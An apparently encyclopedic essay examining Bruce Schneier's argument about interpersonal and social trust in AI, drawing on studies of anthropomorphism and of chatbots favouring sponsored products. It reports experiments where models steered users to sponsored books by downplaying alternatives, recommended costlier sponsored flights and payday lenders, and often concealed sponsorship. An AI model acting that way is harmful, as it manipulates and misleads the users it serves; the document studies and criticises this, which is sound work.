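# Bruce Schneier's "AI and Trust": personal trust, social trust and AI run by corporations

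## The essay and its two kinds of trust

*AI and Trust* (2023), an essay by the American security technologist Bruce Schneier, is about why people trust strangers, companies and machines, and what may go wrong once machines talk like people. Schneier expects people to mistake conversational AI for a friend and the companies behind it to profit from this. He concludes that only government can make such systems trustworthy. His argument starts from a distinction between two kinds of trust, which he draws quickly and with good examples, though it is less clear-cut than the examples suggest.

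Schneier comes from computer security but writes for the general public. According to *About Bruce Schneier*, on his site, Schneier on Security, he has written more than a dozen books, his newsletter and blog reach over 250,000 readers, and he lectures in public policy at Harvard Kennedy School. He sits on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and is chief of security architecture at Inrupt, a company whose software lets people control their personal data.

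The essay began as a lunchtime talk at the Kennedy School on 20 September 2023, which the notice for the Belfer Center's *AI Cyber Lunch* listed as "How AI Breaks Trust". The Belfer Center, a research centre at the school, published the essay on 27 November. Schneier had already written about some of the same issues. His list of *Essays in the Category "Trust"* includes two pieces from earlier that year, written with Nathan Sanders, about whose interests a chatbot serves. He gave a reworked version of the talk at the RSA Conference, a security industry meeting in San Francisco, on 29 April 2025, and the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* published that text on 12 June. His basic outlook has not changed since. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, Schneier (2026) still writes that whether AI supports or diminishes human agency depends mostly on the economic system around it.

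The 2023 essay makes four claims, in this order:

1. There are two kinds of trust, interpersonal and social, and people regularly confuse them.
2. AI will increase the confusion, because people will think of AIs as friends when they are really services.
3. The corporations that control AI will take advantage of the confusion, and will not be trustworthy.
4. Government has the job of creating trust in society, so it must regulate the organisations that control and use AI.

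The later version, *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2025), also makes four claims. It combines the second and third claims of the earlier version and adds a new one, that trust in AI is a security problem and above all a problem of integrity. Integrity means the assurance that data and computation are correct, complete and free of tampering. Schneier also adds a sentence to the first claim, saying that social trust is the kind that matters here.

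### A friend, the post office and four kinds of pressure

Interpersonal trust, in Schneier's sense, is trust in a person's character and intentions. Someone who trusts a friend expects the friend's intentions to shape whatever the friend does, rather than counting on a particular act. Social trust is confidence that strangers, organisations and systems will behave reliably and predictably. It does not require knowing them personally. A person can be confident that a stranger won't steal without knowing whether the stranger wants to.

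Schneier's main example is delivering a parcel. You can ask a friend to carry it across town, or you can pay the post office. You know the friend and how reliable they are, but you can use the post office without knowing anything about the person who carries the parcel. Only the second arrangement can grow to the size of FedEx. Similarly, Schneier says that when he flew to Harvard, he trusted the airline to provide trained and rested pilots more than he trusted his particular pilot. He thinks food from a fast-food restaurant staffed by teenagers is probably safer than food from an expensive restaurant, because corporate procedure guides everything the teenagers do.

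The distinction goes back to *Liars and Outliers* (Schneier, 2012), published eleven years earlier. Schneier begins the book by describing how he let a plumber into his house without checking the man's identity, and asks why such dealings nearly always go well. He argues that every society contains people who could gain by breaking its norms, and that four kinds of pressure keep the number who do so manageable. Moral pressure is internal; most people don't steal because they think it's wrong or would feel guilty. Reputational pressure comes from how others respond to what one does. Institutional pressure comes from rules and laws backed by sanctions. The fourth pressure comes from security systems, such as locks, guards, alarms and audits. It is the only one that can physically stop someone, however untrustworthy, and the only one that an individual can set up alone. Schneier wrote of all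 four, "It's all coercion, really", in a short summary of the book for The WELL's *Inkwell*, an online forum.

In Schneier's 2012 book, morals, reputation, laws and security technologies all served to keep up the general level of what he called impersonal trust, a term borrowed from the sociologist Susan Shapiro. He said outright that he was not really concerned with how specific people come to trust other specific people. In the 2023 essay, Schneier writes that he had failed to appreciate how different the first two pressures are from the last two. Morals and reputation work from person to person, through human connection and mutual vulnerability, and they support interpersonal trust. Laws and security technologies compel people to act in a trustworthy way whatever they feel, and they support social trust. This is a bigger revision than it sounds because it changes the role of reputation.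 In the book, a recommendation from his insurance company was part of what made the plumber safe to let in, whereas the essay groups reputation with the kind of trust found between friends.

Schneier says the difference matters because of scale. We can only know so many people, while a rule can cover people who will never meet. You once needed a personal relationship with a banker to get a loan; now an algorithm decides, and you have many more lenders to choose from. In 2023 he also wrote that social trust "embeds all sorts of bias and prejudice", because a system can only scale if it runs on structure and rules, and the bias gets in through the rules. Such a system is also less flexible because it has to ignore most of the context of a case.

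The essay's passage on bias is one-sided, and the best evidence against it comes from Schneier's own earlier work. *The Automation of Reputation* (Schneier, 2015) tells the same story about lending, but there the small-town lender, who relies on personal reputation, is prone to favour the old-boy network and discriminate against outsiders. Credit scores replaced that lender because the personal method could not grow, and they let people borrow from strangers halfway across the country. Prejudice therefore existed before lending scaled up. Scale plausibly adds uniformity, since a biased scoring rule affects every applicant, while a bigoted banker affects one town. The 2025 text leaves out the passage on bias altogether.

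### Where the criteria come apart

Schneier in effect uses three criteria to separate personal trust from social trust. The first is whether people trust character or behaviour. The second is whether morals and reputation or laws and technology keep the other party honest. The third is how far the trust can reach. The parcel is a good example because it falls on the same side under all three, though the criteria don't always agree.

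Schneier illustrates social trust with the Uber ride. He says that driving a taxi used to be one of the most dangerous jobs in the country and that Uber changed that. Driver and passenger don't know each other, but the rules and the technology let each be confident that the other will not cheat or attack. Both are under constant surveillance and compete for star ratings. This is plainly social trust, both in its reach and in what the passenger trusts. But a star rating is a reputation, which Schneier's distinction assigns to personal trust. In 2015 he listed Uber ratings with eBay rankings and Amazon reviews as "reputational systems", and he called credit scores a technological reputation system too.

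The distinction can be repaired fairly easily by treating a star average as a technology that uses reputation as its input. Wilson and De Paoli (2019) take a similar view of such systems in *On the ethical and political agency of online reputation systems*, writing that the main way of helping trust along online has been to try to reduce or even remove the need for it. A passenger who sees a score of 4.9 learns nothing about the driver's character and doesn't need to. But after this repair, only small-scale reputation, which spreads through acquaintances, marks out interpersonal trust. The two kinds of trust are then distinguished by scale rather than by how trust is enforced.

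Corporations raise the same problem. In 2023 Schneier wrote that they are exactly as immoral as "the law and their reputations" allow. If that is right, reputation restrains organisations that deal with millions of strangers, without any human connection or mutual vulnerability. His 2012 book also says that both individuals and organisations feel strong pressure to avoid a bad name. By 2025 he had changed the sentence, so that corporations are as immoral "as they can get away with". The change makes the text more consistent, but reputation still restrains an airline after a crash. If reputation can discipline firms at scale, government is not the only source of social trust, and anyone arguing for regulation has to show where reputation fails, which is most likely in conduct that customers can't see.

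A person can also trust someone in both ways at once. A patient may have known a family doctor for twenty years and trust her as a person, while also relying on the medical school, the licence and the malpractice courts. Schneier counts doctors, lawyers and accountants as fiduciaries, professionals whom the law obliges to act in their clients' best interests. In these cases the law, which he treats as an instrument of social trust, demands something very like the loyalty of a friend. It therefore seems better to read his two kinds of trust as attitudes that a person can hold, separately or together, towards the same party than as categories of relationship. Most of his argument still holds on that reading. The mistake he warns of is then placing personal trust in something that can support only social trust.

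### Is social trust only reliance?

Philosophers had been working on a related distinction for decades. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means relying on their goodwill. When we trust others, we accept that they could harm us but don't expect them to. Mere reliance can rest on anything dependable, including habit, fear or greed. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not let down, let alone betrayed. Baier also writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust". For example, customers may have no choice but to keep buying from a shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves.

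Schneier describes reliance without trust once, though not in those terms. He says people are forced to trust the local police because there is no other law enforcement in town, then corrects this to the more precise claim that they have no choice but to entrust themselves to the police. Elsewhere he almost equates trust with reliance, defining interpersonal trust as "a general reliance" on a friend's good behaviour.

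Baier's distinction between trust and reliance doesn't match Schneier's distinction between interpersonal and social trust. Baier finds trust among strangers and even enemies, as when soldiers lay down their arms and raise a white flag, or when a traveller asks a passer-by for directions in a foreign city. By Schneier's definition, the traveller's trust is social because the passer-by is a stranger. Yet the traveller has hardly any reason to believe the answer except the passer-by's decency, which Schneier treats as a mechanism of interpersonal trust. Baier also allows trust and reliance to mix. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits and also trust him not to want his customers harmed, at least as long as that wish costs him nothing.

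The objection to Schneier is clearest in work on AI. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reviews the conditions that philosophers place on trust. AI can meet the first three, since the truster can have confidence in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But trust also requires that betrayal be possible and that the trusted party act out of goodwill or commitment to the relationship, and Ryan thinks AI fails here. Another account drops these last two requirements and treats trust as a rational prediction from past conduct, but Ryan thinks it describes only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him but can't trust him, and if he treated them badly he would disappoint them without betraying them.

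It is hard to see a difference between that employer and Schneier's stranger, whom the law keeps honest whether or not they want to steal. Schneier even says his confidence in airlines, restaurants and cash machines "is no more than reliability and predictability". On this view, what Schneier calls social trust is only reliance.

Schneier could agree that social trust is only reliance. In 2012 he suggested thinking of this second kind of trust "more as confidence", and of the corresponding trustworthiness as compliance. His warning about AI friends doesn't depend on the word "trust". If a service deserves only reliance, giving it the trust that suits a friend is an even plainer error. Ordinary speech would also support him if he kept the word. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics from December 2024, points out that people routinely take themselves to trust their own well-kept car and distrust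 the neighbour's old wreck, and that a theory on which they are all mistaken needs to explain why.

But if Schneier agreed, he would have to give up the idea of betrayal, which he uses when he says he wants AI that won't "secretly betray your trust to someone else". On Baier's and Ryan's accounts, nobody can betray mere reliance. A broken lift, for example, doesn't betray the people waiting for it. So he has a reason to want a stronger notion of trust, and his own book contains the start of one. He noted there that everyone can predict that a habitual thief will try to steal, but this doesn't make anyone trust the thief. He was interested instead in the expectation that people will follow the norms of their group. That expectation concerns what people ought to do as well as what they will do, so someone who fails to meet it has done more than prove a prediction wrong.

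Several philosophers' accounts of trust would help Schneier build on this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that to trust someone is to rely on them to meet a commitment, whatever their motives. If a colleague always happens to bring too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you are only relying on him, but if the two of you have an understanding about it, you trust him and can fairly feel betrayed when he brings nothing. A post office that sells next-day delivery has made such a commitment. Karen Jones does require goodwill, but she thinks firms and government bodies can have it. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) summarises Kelp and Simion's account, in which trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations and goodwill is optional. Ryan also says that eBay's users can trust the company, though they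 only rely on its website and algorithms.

This is probably Schneier's best answer, and it changes where social trust in AI should be directed. People would rely on the software and trust, or decline to trust, the company that runs it. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) make that separation explicit in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study mostly by researchers at Google. They use "trust" more loosely than Ryan would like, partly because some users experience their dealings with an assistant as trust even when they know it is a machine. But they distinguish trust in the assistant from trust in its developer, and competence trust from alignment trust. Competence trust is the belief that the assistant can do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user. They add that trust in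 the developer is institutional, because a user cannot discern the motives of individuals inside a large organisation.

Schneier's distinction between personal and social trust tends to blur these. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend and lets it book holidays, but the assistant is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to the user. Schneier would rightly say that the user has mistaken a service for a friend. Yet every booking may go through smoothly, and the favouritism may be consistent. If social trust were only confidence in reliable and predictable behaviour, this assistant would deserve it, just as the habitual thief would.

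## Why people may mistake an AI service for a friend

Schneier predicts that people will think of AI services as friends. This friend/service confusion is a category error, in which people give a service the kind of trust that suits a friend. A user who makes this mistake is less likely to wonder who paid for an assistant's hotel recommendations. Schneier bases his prediction on how people already treat companies. They use the same grammar for companies as for people, imagine relationships with brands, and live under laws that give corporations some of the rights of persons. Companies encourage this with mascots and with social media accounts that have personalities. In his talk, Schneier said that corporations "like" it when people make this mistake, then noticed that he had just made it himself by talking about them as if they were people.

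Schneier thinks people are primed to see anything that speaks their language as a person, even a cartoon character. They also tend to assume that a thing works inside the way it appears on the surface, which is true of human beings. A government office is bureaucratic inside and out, so nobody takes it for a person. Companies are more confusing because customers can mistake the organisation for its spokesperson. AI is the extreme case because it talks like a person but is a system inside. Schneier therefore expects people to attribute a mind to it and give it interpersonal trust.

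The 2025 version of the essay drops the passage about interface and implementation. This is a loss, because that passage explained why fluent speech would mislead people about the organisation behind it.

An AI service could seem like a person without seeming like a friend, so Schneier's argument needs something more. A car salesman is a person and speaks the customer's language, but few customers take him for a friend. The best candidate Schneier offers for the missing step is intimacy. He expects people to keep a personal assistant with them all day and let it learn from everything they do. He expects it to notice their moods and act as therapist, life coach and relationship counsellor, which takes more access than any search engine or email provider has had. It will also, he says, have a personality "optimized to exactly what you like and respond to".

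Schneier also argues that companies chose to give AI a humanlike interface. They could have made it more like a search engine, he says, but they want people to mistake the service for a friend. In November 2026 he repeated that chatbots personify themselves because of a design choice, made by organisations trying to maximise market share and profit. He also claims that people will often have no choice but to "entrust" themselves to AI, as they do to the local police, and that the confusion will help to hide this, because a user fixated on the apparent person forgets the company. In 2025 he repeated the claim about lack of choice but not the claim that the confusion hides it. He may have been right to leave that out, since a company doesn't need to deceive people who have no alternative. The confusion matters more where users do have a choice, for example over what to tell an assistant and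 whether to check its advice.

### Does a humanlike chatbot win more trust?

The broadest test across countries comes from *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). In its first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, in their own languages and on everyday topics such as food. The researchers told everyone they were talking to a chatbot and instructed it not to pose as human. About 68% still rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious.

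When the researchers asked in open questions what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. People wrote about how the conversation flowed (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). This fits Schneier's premise about interfaces fairly well, since people judged the chatbot by how it behaved in conversation, but it fits less well with the idea that they then infer that it has a mind. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that questionnaire items about consciousness may themselves prompt people to agree.

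In the second study, 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of the chatbot. The researchers varied its presentation and sociability independently (a 2×2 design). The humanlike presentation included a name (Alex, in English), a human emoji, informal writing and replies at varying speeds, while the machinelike one had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. The sociable versions showed warmth and empathy and asked follow-up questions, while the others kept to facts and tasks. The version that was humanlike in both respects scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the version that was humanlike in neither. People also wrote more to it, though the difference in engagement was small (d = 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation).

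To measure trust, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave each participant 100 points, convertible to money, and let them send any share to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that share, and the chatbot decided how much to give back. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and the least humanlike versions (d = 0.002), and further tests ruled out a difference as large as d = 0.2.

This experiment is the best evidence against Schneier's prediction, though it doesn't quite match the case he describes. The researchers told players that the chatbot aimed to maximise its own points, whereas Schneier worries about people who aren't thinking about the other side's interests. A friendly manner may increase trust more in an adviser whose motives nobody has mentioned than in a declared opponent. But this difference can't fully explain the result, because players' own ratings of how much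 they trusted the chatbot didn't rise overall either.

The results also differed by country. In Brazil, humanlike design raised people's trust ratings, their sense that the chatbot would make a good friend and their willingness to use it again. In Japan, all three fell, but only among people who got the humanlike presentation without the sociable manner. These comparisons were exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country, so they do little more than justify repeating the experiment in both countries.

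Participants in the studies by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues typed about food for a few minutes, which is very different from using an assistant that someone carries around all day. The researchers also used only one model, from August 2024, and an upload problem meant that they never formally registered their plan for the second study. Three of the four researchers are Google employees, and the fourth did the work at Google Research. They conclude that risk is not inherent in humanlike design, which is fair for small talk but too broad as a general finding.

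Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* that a chatbot's warmth made it seem more human but increased trust much less than its competence did. They recruited 115 people in Los Angeles, most of them young, and had 58 of them talk to a chatbot, varying its warmth and competence across three levels each. Going from the lowest to the highest warmth made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human on a seven-point scale, while competence made no clear difference. Competence raised trust by 2.3 points, and warmth raised it by 0.6. People felt closer to the chatbot when they discussed relationships or healthy living than when they discussed biology or history, but they didn't trust it more.

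Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them an answer the participants believed came from ChatGPT. Participants who thought ChatGPT more intelligent followed its advice more often. Those who thought it more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general, but did not follow it more often.

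"Trust" in these experiments seems to mean mostly a belief that the chatbot is right. That is trust in its competence, whereas Schneier is concerned with trust in an AI's intentions. The results fit another failure on his 2023 list better: "mistaken expertise", in which an AI seems to know more than it does because it acts confidently. People can make that mistake without taking the AI for a friend.

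Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, measured trust in a chatbot's goodwill. They had 1,256 people ask a chatbot for investment advice and varied its picture, name and style of writing. None of these changes directly affected trust. But across all the versions, people who found the adviser more humanlike also trusted it more, and the correlation was higher for trust based on warmth and goodwill (0.59) than for trust in its competence (0.39). This is roughly what Schneier would expect, but the same pattern would appear if some people like chatbots and therefore rate them as both more human and more caring.

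### Weeks and months of use

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a randomised trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used steering vectors, which directly change a model's internal activity, to set how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship through behaviours such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. On a scale from tool to friend, users of the relationship-seeking versions placed their chatbot about 14 points closer to "friend" than users of the relationship-avoiding versions did, though on average they still saw it as more of a tool. The difference was present after a week and then held steady.

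Relationship-seeking chatbots also made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100. People relied on them more (by 2.7 points), which included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot and acting on its advice, and felt more comfortable sharing personal information (by 2.5 points). These last two effects are small, but they are in the direction Schneier predicts and matter most for his argument, because they are ways a company could profit from misplaced trust.

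The trial also gives some support to his claim about design. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Yet users didn't find the friendlier chatbots more helpful. They found them more engaging, by 11 points in the first session, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth as people grew to like the plainer ones more. So companies could probably sell a less personal assistant, as Schneier says.

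It's less clear that companies want people to be confused. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of participants said they would prefer an even more humanlike chatbot. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the friendliness comes from companies training models on people's preferences in single conversations, where a friendly manner appeals most. A company could therefore end up with a very friendly product without planning to mislead its users. The friendliness would still be a profitable design choice, but Schneier's claim about motive would be wrong.

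Many people already use AI for company. A third of the participants in the UK trial had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavier use had slightly lower well-being, and those who used the chatbots more spent less time with other people in person. But 63% of the original sample had dropped out, and the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots reduced that time or people used them because they already had little company. Even if chatbots did reduce it, this harm is different from the one Schneier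 describes, because an entirely honest companion could cause it.

### Friends that people know are services

In the second survey by Zhang and colleagues, the 331 people who were still using chatbots described the relationship in their own words. About 42% described a supportive companion, about 40% described a tool, assistant or system, and more than half gave more than one kind of description. If people can call the same chatbot both a companion and a tool, perhaps they aren't making the category error Schneier describes.

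In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika and interviewed 30. Participants formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities, a combination the researchers call bounded personhood. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that people consistently ascribe beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledge don't have them. Similarly, a filmgoer can cry over a character while knowing the character isn't real.

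Some people don't clearly separate what they feel about an AI from what they believe about it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* acknowledges that some people are only pretending when they talk as if an AI had a mind, but warns that many others seem sincere. In the UK trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by about 5 points, though most still didn't believe it.

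Still, the objection seems right about a large share of users, and Schneier would do better to claim less. His argument works if the feeling of friendship changes how people behave towards a service, even if they don't believe it is a friend. Crying over a film character is harmless partly because the character can't ask the viewer for her address. Someone who knows that a company runs her chatbot may still tell it what she would tell a friend, and the company gets the information either way. If the harm happens this way, reminding people that they are talking to a machine won't help much, since they already know.

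Schneier has nonetheless proposed such a reminder with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, Schneier and Raghavan (2025) say they want all talking AIs to use a ring modulator, which multiplies the voice signal by a steady tone and gives it a metallic buzz. The Daleks in *Doctor Who* got their voices this way in the 1960s. They propose a standard frequency of about 30 to 80 Hz and a minimum strength of perhaps 20%. The effect takes little computing power, works in real time and leaves the words intelligible. Schneier and Raghavan also want a signal that listeners can recognise in any language and from even a second of audio, which they think labels can't provide.

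A buzzing voice would be a good way to tell people that the caller is a machine, at least when an honest company is responsible. Schneier and Raghavan don't expect scammers to comply. The buzz would probably do much less to prevent attachment, because it can't affect text and deliberately doesn't change what the AI says. In the investment experiment by Reani and colleagues, the style of writing did most to make the chatbot seem human, and a human name had no effect. A buzzing voice may still feel like a friend's if it asks how your mother's operation went. Schneier thinks companies want the confusion, so it is odd that he addresses the proposal to "responsible AI companies" rather than to legislators.

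### Could an AI ever be a friend?

Schneier and Raghavan say that "An AI cannot be a friend", and Schneier writes in both versions of his essay that we can "never" make AI into our friends. He gives little argument for this. If the reason is that AIs have no minds or agency of their own, "never" is too strong. Schneier writes that AIs lack agency and that a human is always responsible for what they do, but he adds, "Maybe that won't be true forever". *Three frameworks for AI mentality* treats it as an open scientific question whether people are right to attribute mental states to AI.

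A better reason to doubt AI friendship is that someone else controls the AI. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) criticises earlier work for focusing only on what the AI would need to be or do, and for treating the provider as an extra "layer" in a relationship between two parties. It describes users who found a companion "cold", "distant" and "a different person" after a change partway through the relationship. Human friends change too, but no company can change them overnight. This objection holds whether or not the AI has a mind.

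It doesn't justify "never" either, because it wouldn't apply if no outsider could alter the AI. An AI that its user could alter instead would hardly be more like a friend. But Schneier could drop "never" without weakening the rest of his case. His warning about exploitation requires only that companies control the assistants people use now, and that users can't easily tell when a company is using that control against them.

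## When an assistant also works for someone else

Schneier calls a service a double agent if it appears to work for its user but also secretly works for its owner. In his example, a chatbot recommends an airline or hotel, and the user takes this as advice about the best deal, but the airline or hotel may have paid the chatbot's company a kickback. A chatbot could also slant its explanation of a political issue towards whichever party paid the most. Besides the risk of people mistaking AI services for friends, he warns that people will often have no choice but to rely on AI, and that attackers will hack it.

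Schneier argues that companies will build AI assistants that are double agents, working for the company while appearing to work only for the user. His reason is that companies pursue profit, and surveillance and manipulation have been profitable on the internet. He expects the corporations that control most AI to use it the same way, and he argues that AI's ability to hold a conversation will help them hide their motive.

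In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) support the claim about the internet with the history of Google, which typically gets 80% to 90% of its revenue from advertising. They say Google's search engine now serves the company's needs much more than its users', and that people sometimes can't tell paid results from ordinary ones. They expect AI to have more influence than search because it can respond to a person's particular questions and worries, which they compare to talking with the author of a textbook instead of reading it.

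FedEx and the airlines also pursue profit, yet Schneier uses them as examples of services that people can trust, so profit alone can't explain why an assistant would betray its user. Schneier would say that the law keeps airlines honest, which is surely part of the answer. Another part is that FedEx's customers find out whether their parcels arrived, while someone who asks a chatbot for a hotel may never hear about the better one it left out. If nobody notices the favouritism, the company loses no customers over it. The argument therefore depends heavily on Schneier's claim that conversation hides the motive.

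### Reliable but disloyal

An assistant that consistently favours airlines that pay to be recommended is reliable but not trustworthy, so a trustworthy service must be more than reliable. Schneier seems to accept this implicitly, since his description of trustworthy AI includes working "in your interest", which requires loyalty.

A program doesn't need feelings to be loyal in this sense. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, describe an assistant's choice between products with a simple formula:

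assistant's score for a product = β × user's benefit + γ × company's benefit

The user's benefit is what the product is worth to them minus its price, divided by their wealth. The company's benefit is its basic profit on the sale plus a percentage of the price as commission. The assistant gives the user's benefit a weight of β and the company's a weight of γ. An assistant that is completely loyal to the user has a γ of zero. An assistant with a large γ can be just as predictable, as long as its weights don't change.

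The formula also helps show when a kickback does harm. If every hotel pays the same flat fee, every score rises equally and the ranking doesn't change. If every hotel pays the same percentage of its price, the assistant leans towards expensive hotels, and if only some hotels pay, it leans towards those. A company can therefore earn money from recommendations without making its assistant disloyal, as long as the payments don't affect the ranking.

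Schneier's definition of a double agent also includes secrecy. A company that labels every paid recommendation no longer hides the sponsorship, but its assistant may still favour the sponsor. That bias might not matter much if people could use the label to protect themselves.

### What models do when researchers ask them to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether labels help. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, and the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

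| How participants saw the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade and hide the intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

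Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Detection accuracy is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Telling the model to persuade raised the rate at which people chose sponsored books, with similar effects across all five models. Switching from search to chat made no significant difference by itself. The warning and the "Sponsored" labels together lowered the rate by less than 6 percentage points, which was not a significant change. Telling the model to hide its intent made it less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as with search.

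These results support Schneier's worry but suggest a slightly different reason for it. He says conversation will help AI hide its agenda. Here, conversation mainly gave the seller much more influence over people's choices. Most people didn't notice the paid placement in conversation, but they were even worse at spotting it on the search page, where it hardly affected what they chose.

The models also persuaded people by playing down the other books, which a label saying that someone paid for the sponsored book doesn't reveal. They often described the other books flatly and briefly or added caveats, and they wrote on average 67 more words about each sponsored book. Outright false claims were rare. Conversations where the model did more to play down the other books were more likely to end with a sponsored choice.

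It's less clear that the readers lost much. The researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of their book, and about a third kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues think this shows that the models created real conviction. It may also show that the sponsored books were good, since the whole catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and about 1 point in the search group. A few people seemed to mind the promotion, but most who had kept their book still wanted it.

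Earlier work found that people may even prefer a chatbot with hidden ads. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product mentions into its replies, and tested it on 179 people. Those who got unlabelled ads rated the replies more credible and helpful than people who got no ads did. About half of those shown a "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it. Once participants learned about the ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive. Each version of the chatbot had only about thirty users, so the difference in ratings is less certain than the finding that people overlook ads.

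The cost to the user is easier to measure with flights. Wu and colleagues gave 23 models the role of an assistant on a booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and one that cost about half as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, Qwen-3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Since the models were free to ignore the encouragement, this spread partly reflects how the companies trained them.

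Models that protected users in one test didn't always do so in another. When a user asked to book a particular airline, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average the models left out the sponsorship in about 65% of those cases. Claude 4.5 Opus left it out 98% of the time, although it was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight. In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions encouraged promoting payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Nine of ten models suggested such a lender at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

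Wu and colleagues also tried telling the models to act only in the customer's interest. This worked on many of them, though often only partly, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended the sponsored flight more often after this instruction, sometimes over 90% of the time. A company could therefore fail to get a loyal assistant even if it wanted one. Schneier, who focuses on corporate motives, tends to overlook this possibility.

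*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test with one older model, GPT-3.5, and varied both the commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed the model's recommendations, but raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 made it recommend the expensive flight about 80 percentage points more often. GPT-3.5 didn't act much like a profit maximiser itself, since it followed the hint when the user could afford the flight, largely regardless of how much the site would earn. The profit motive came from the site's instructions, which fits Schneier's view that responsibility lies with the people and companies that control AI.

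Maier and colleagues found that users can defend themselves quite easily by adding one sentence to their request, which asks the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models, and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models. But this sentence also tells the assistant which flight to choose, so it wouldn't help someone who wants a good novel and has no simple rule for picking one. The user also has to suspect a problem, and most readers in the book experiment didn't.

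The exact percentages in the flight tests aren't very reliable. Maier and colleagues used other language models to judge the replies, and one model classified 47% of a thousand replies as sponsored, while another classified 71% of the same replies that way. More importantly, the researchers in all these experiments told or encouraged the models to promote something. The results therefore show what a company could do with a few lines of instructions, but not that the chatbots people use every day behave this way.

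### Ads in ChatGPT, no ads in Claude

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, a cheaper subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads don't influence the answers and are always labelled and separate from them. Advertisers don't see anyone's chats and learn only totals, such as how many people clicked. OpenAI said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects, such as health and politics, during the test. The more expensive Plus and Pro subscriptions have no ads, and people on the free version can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

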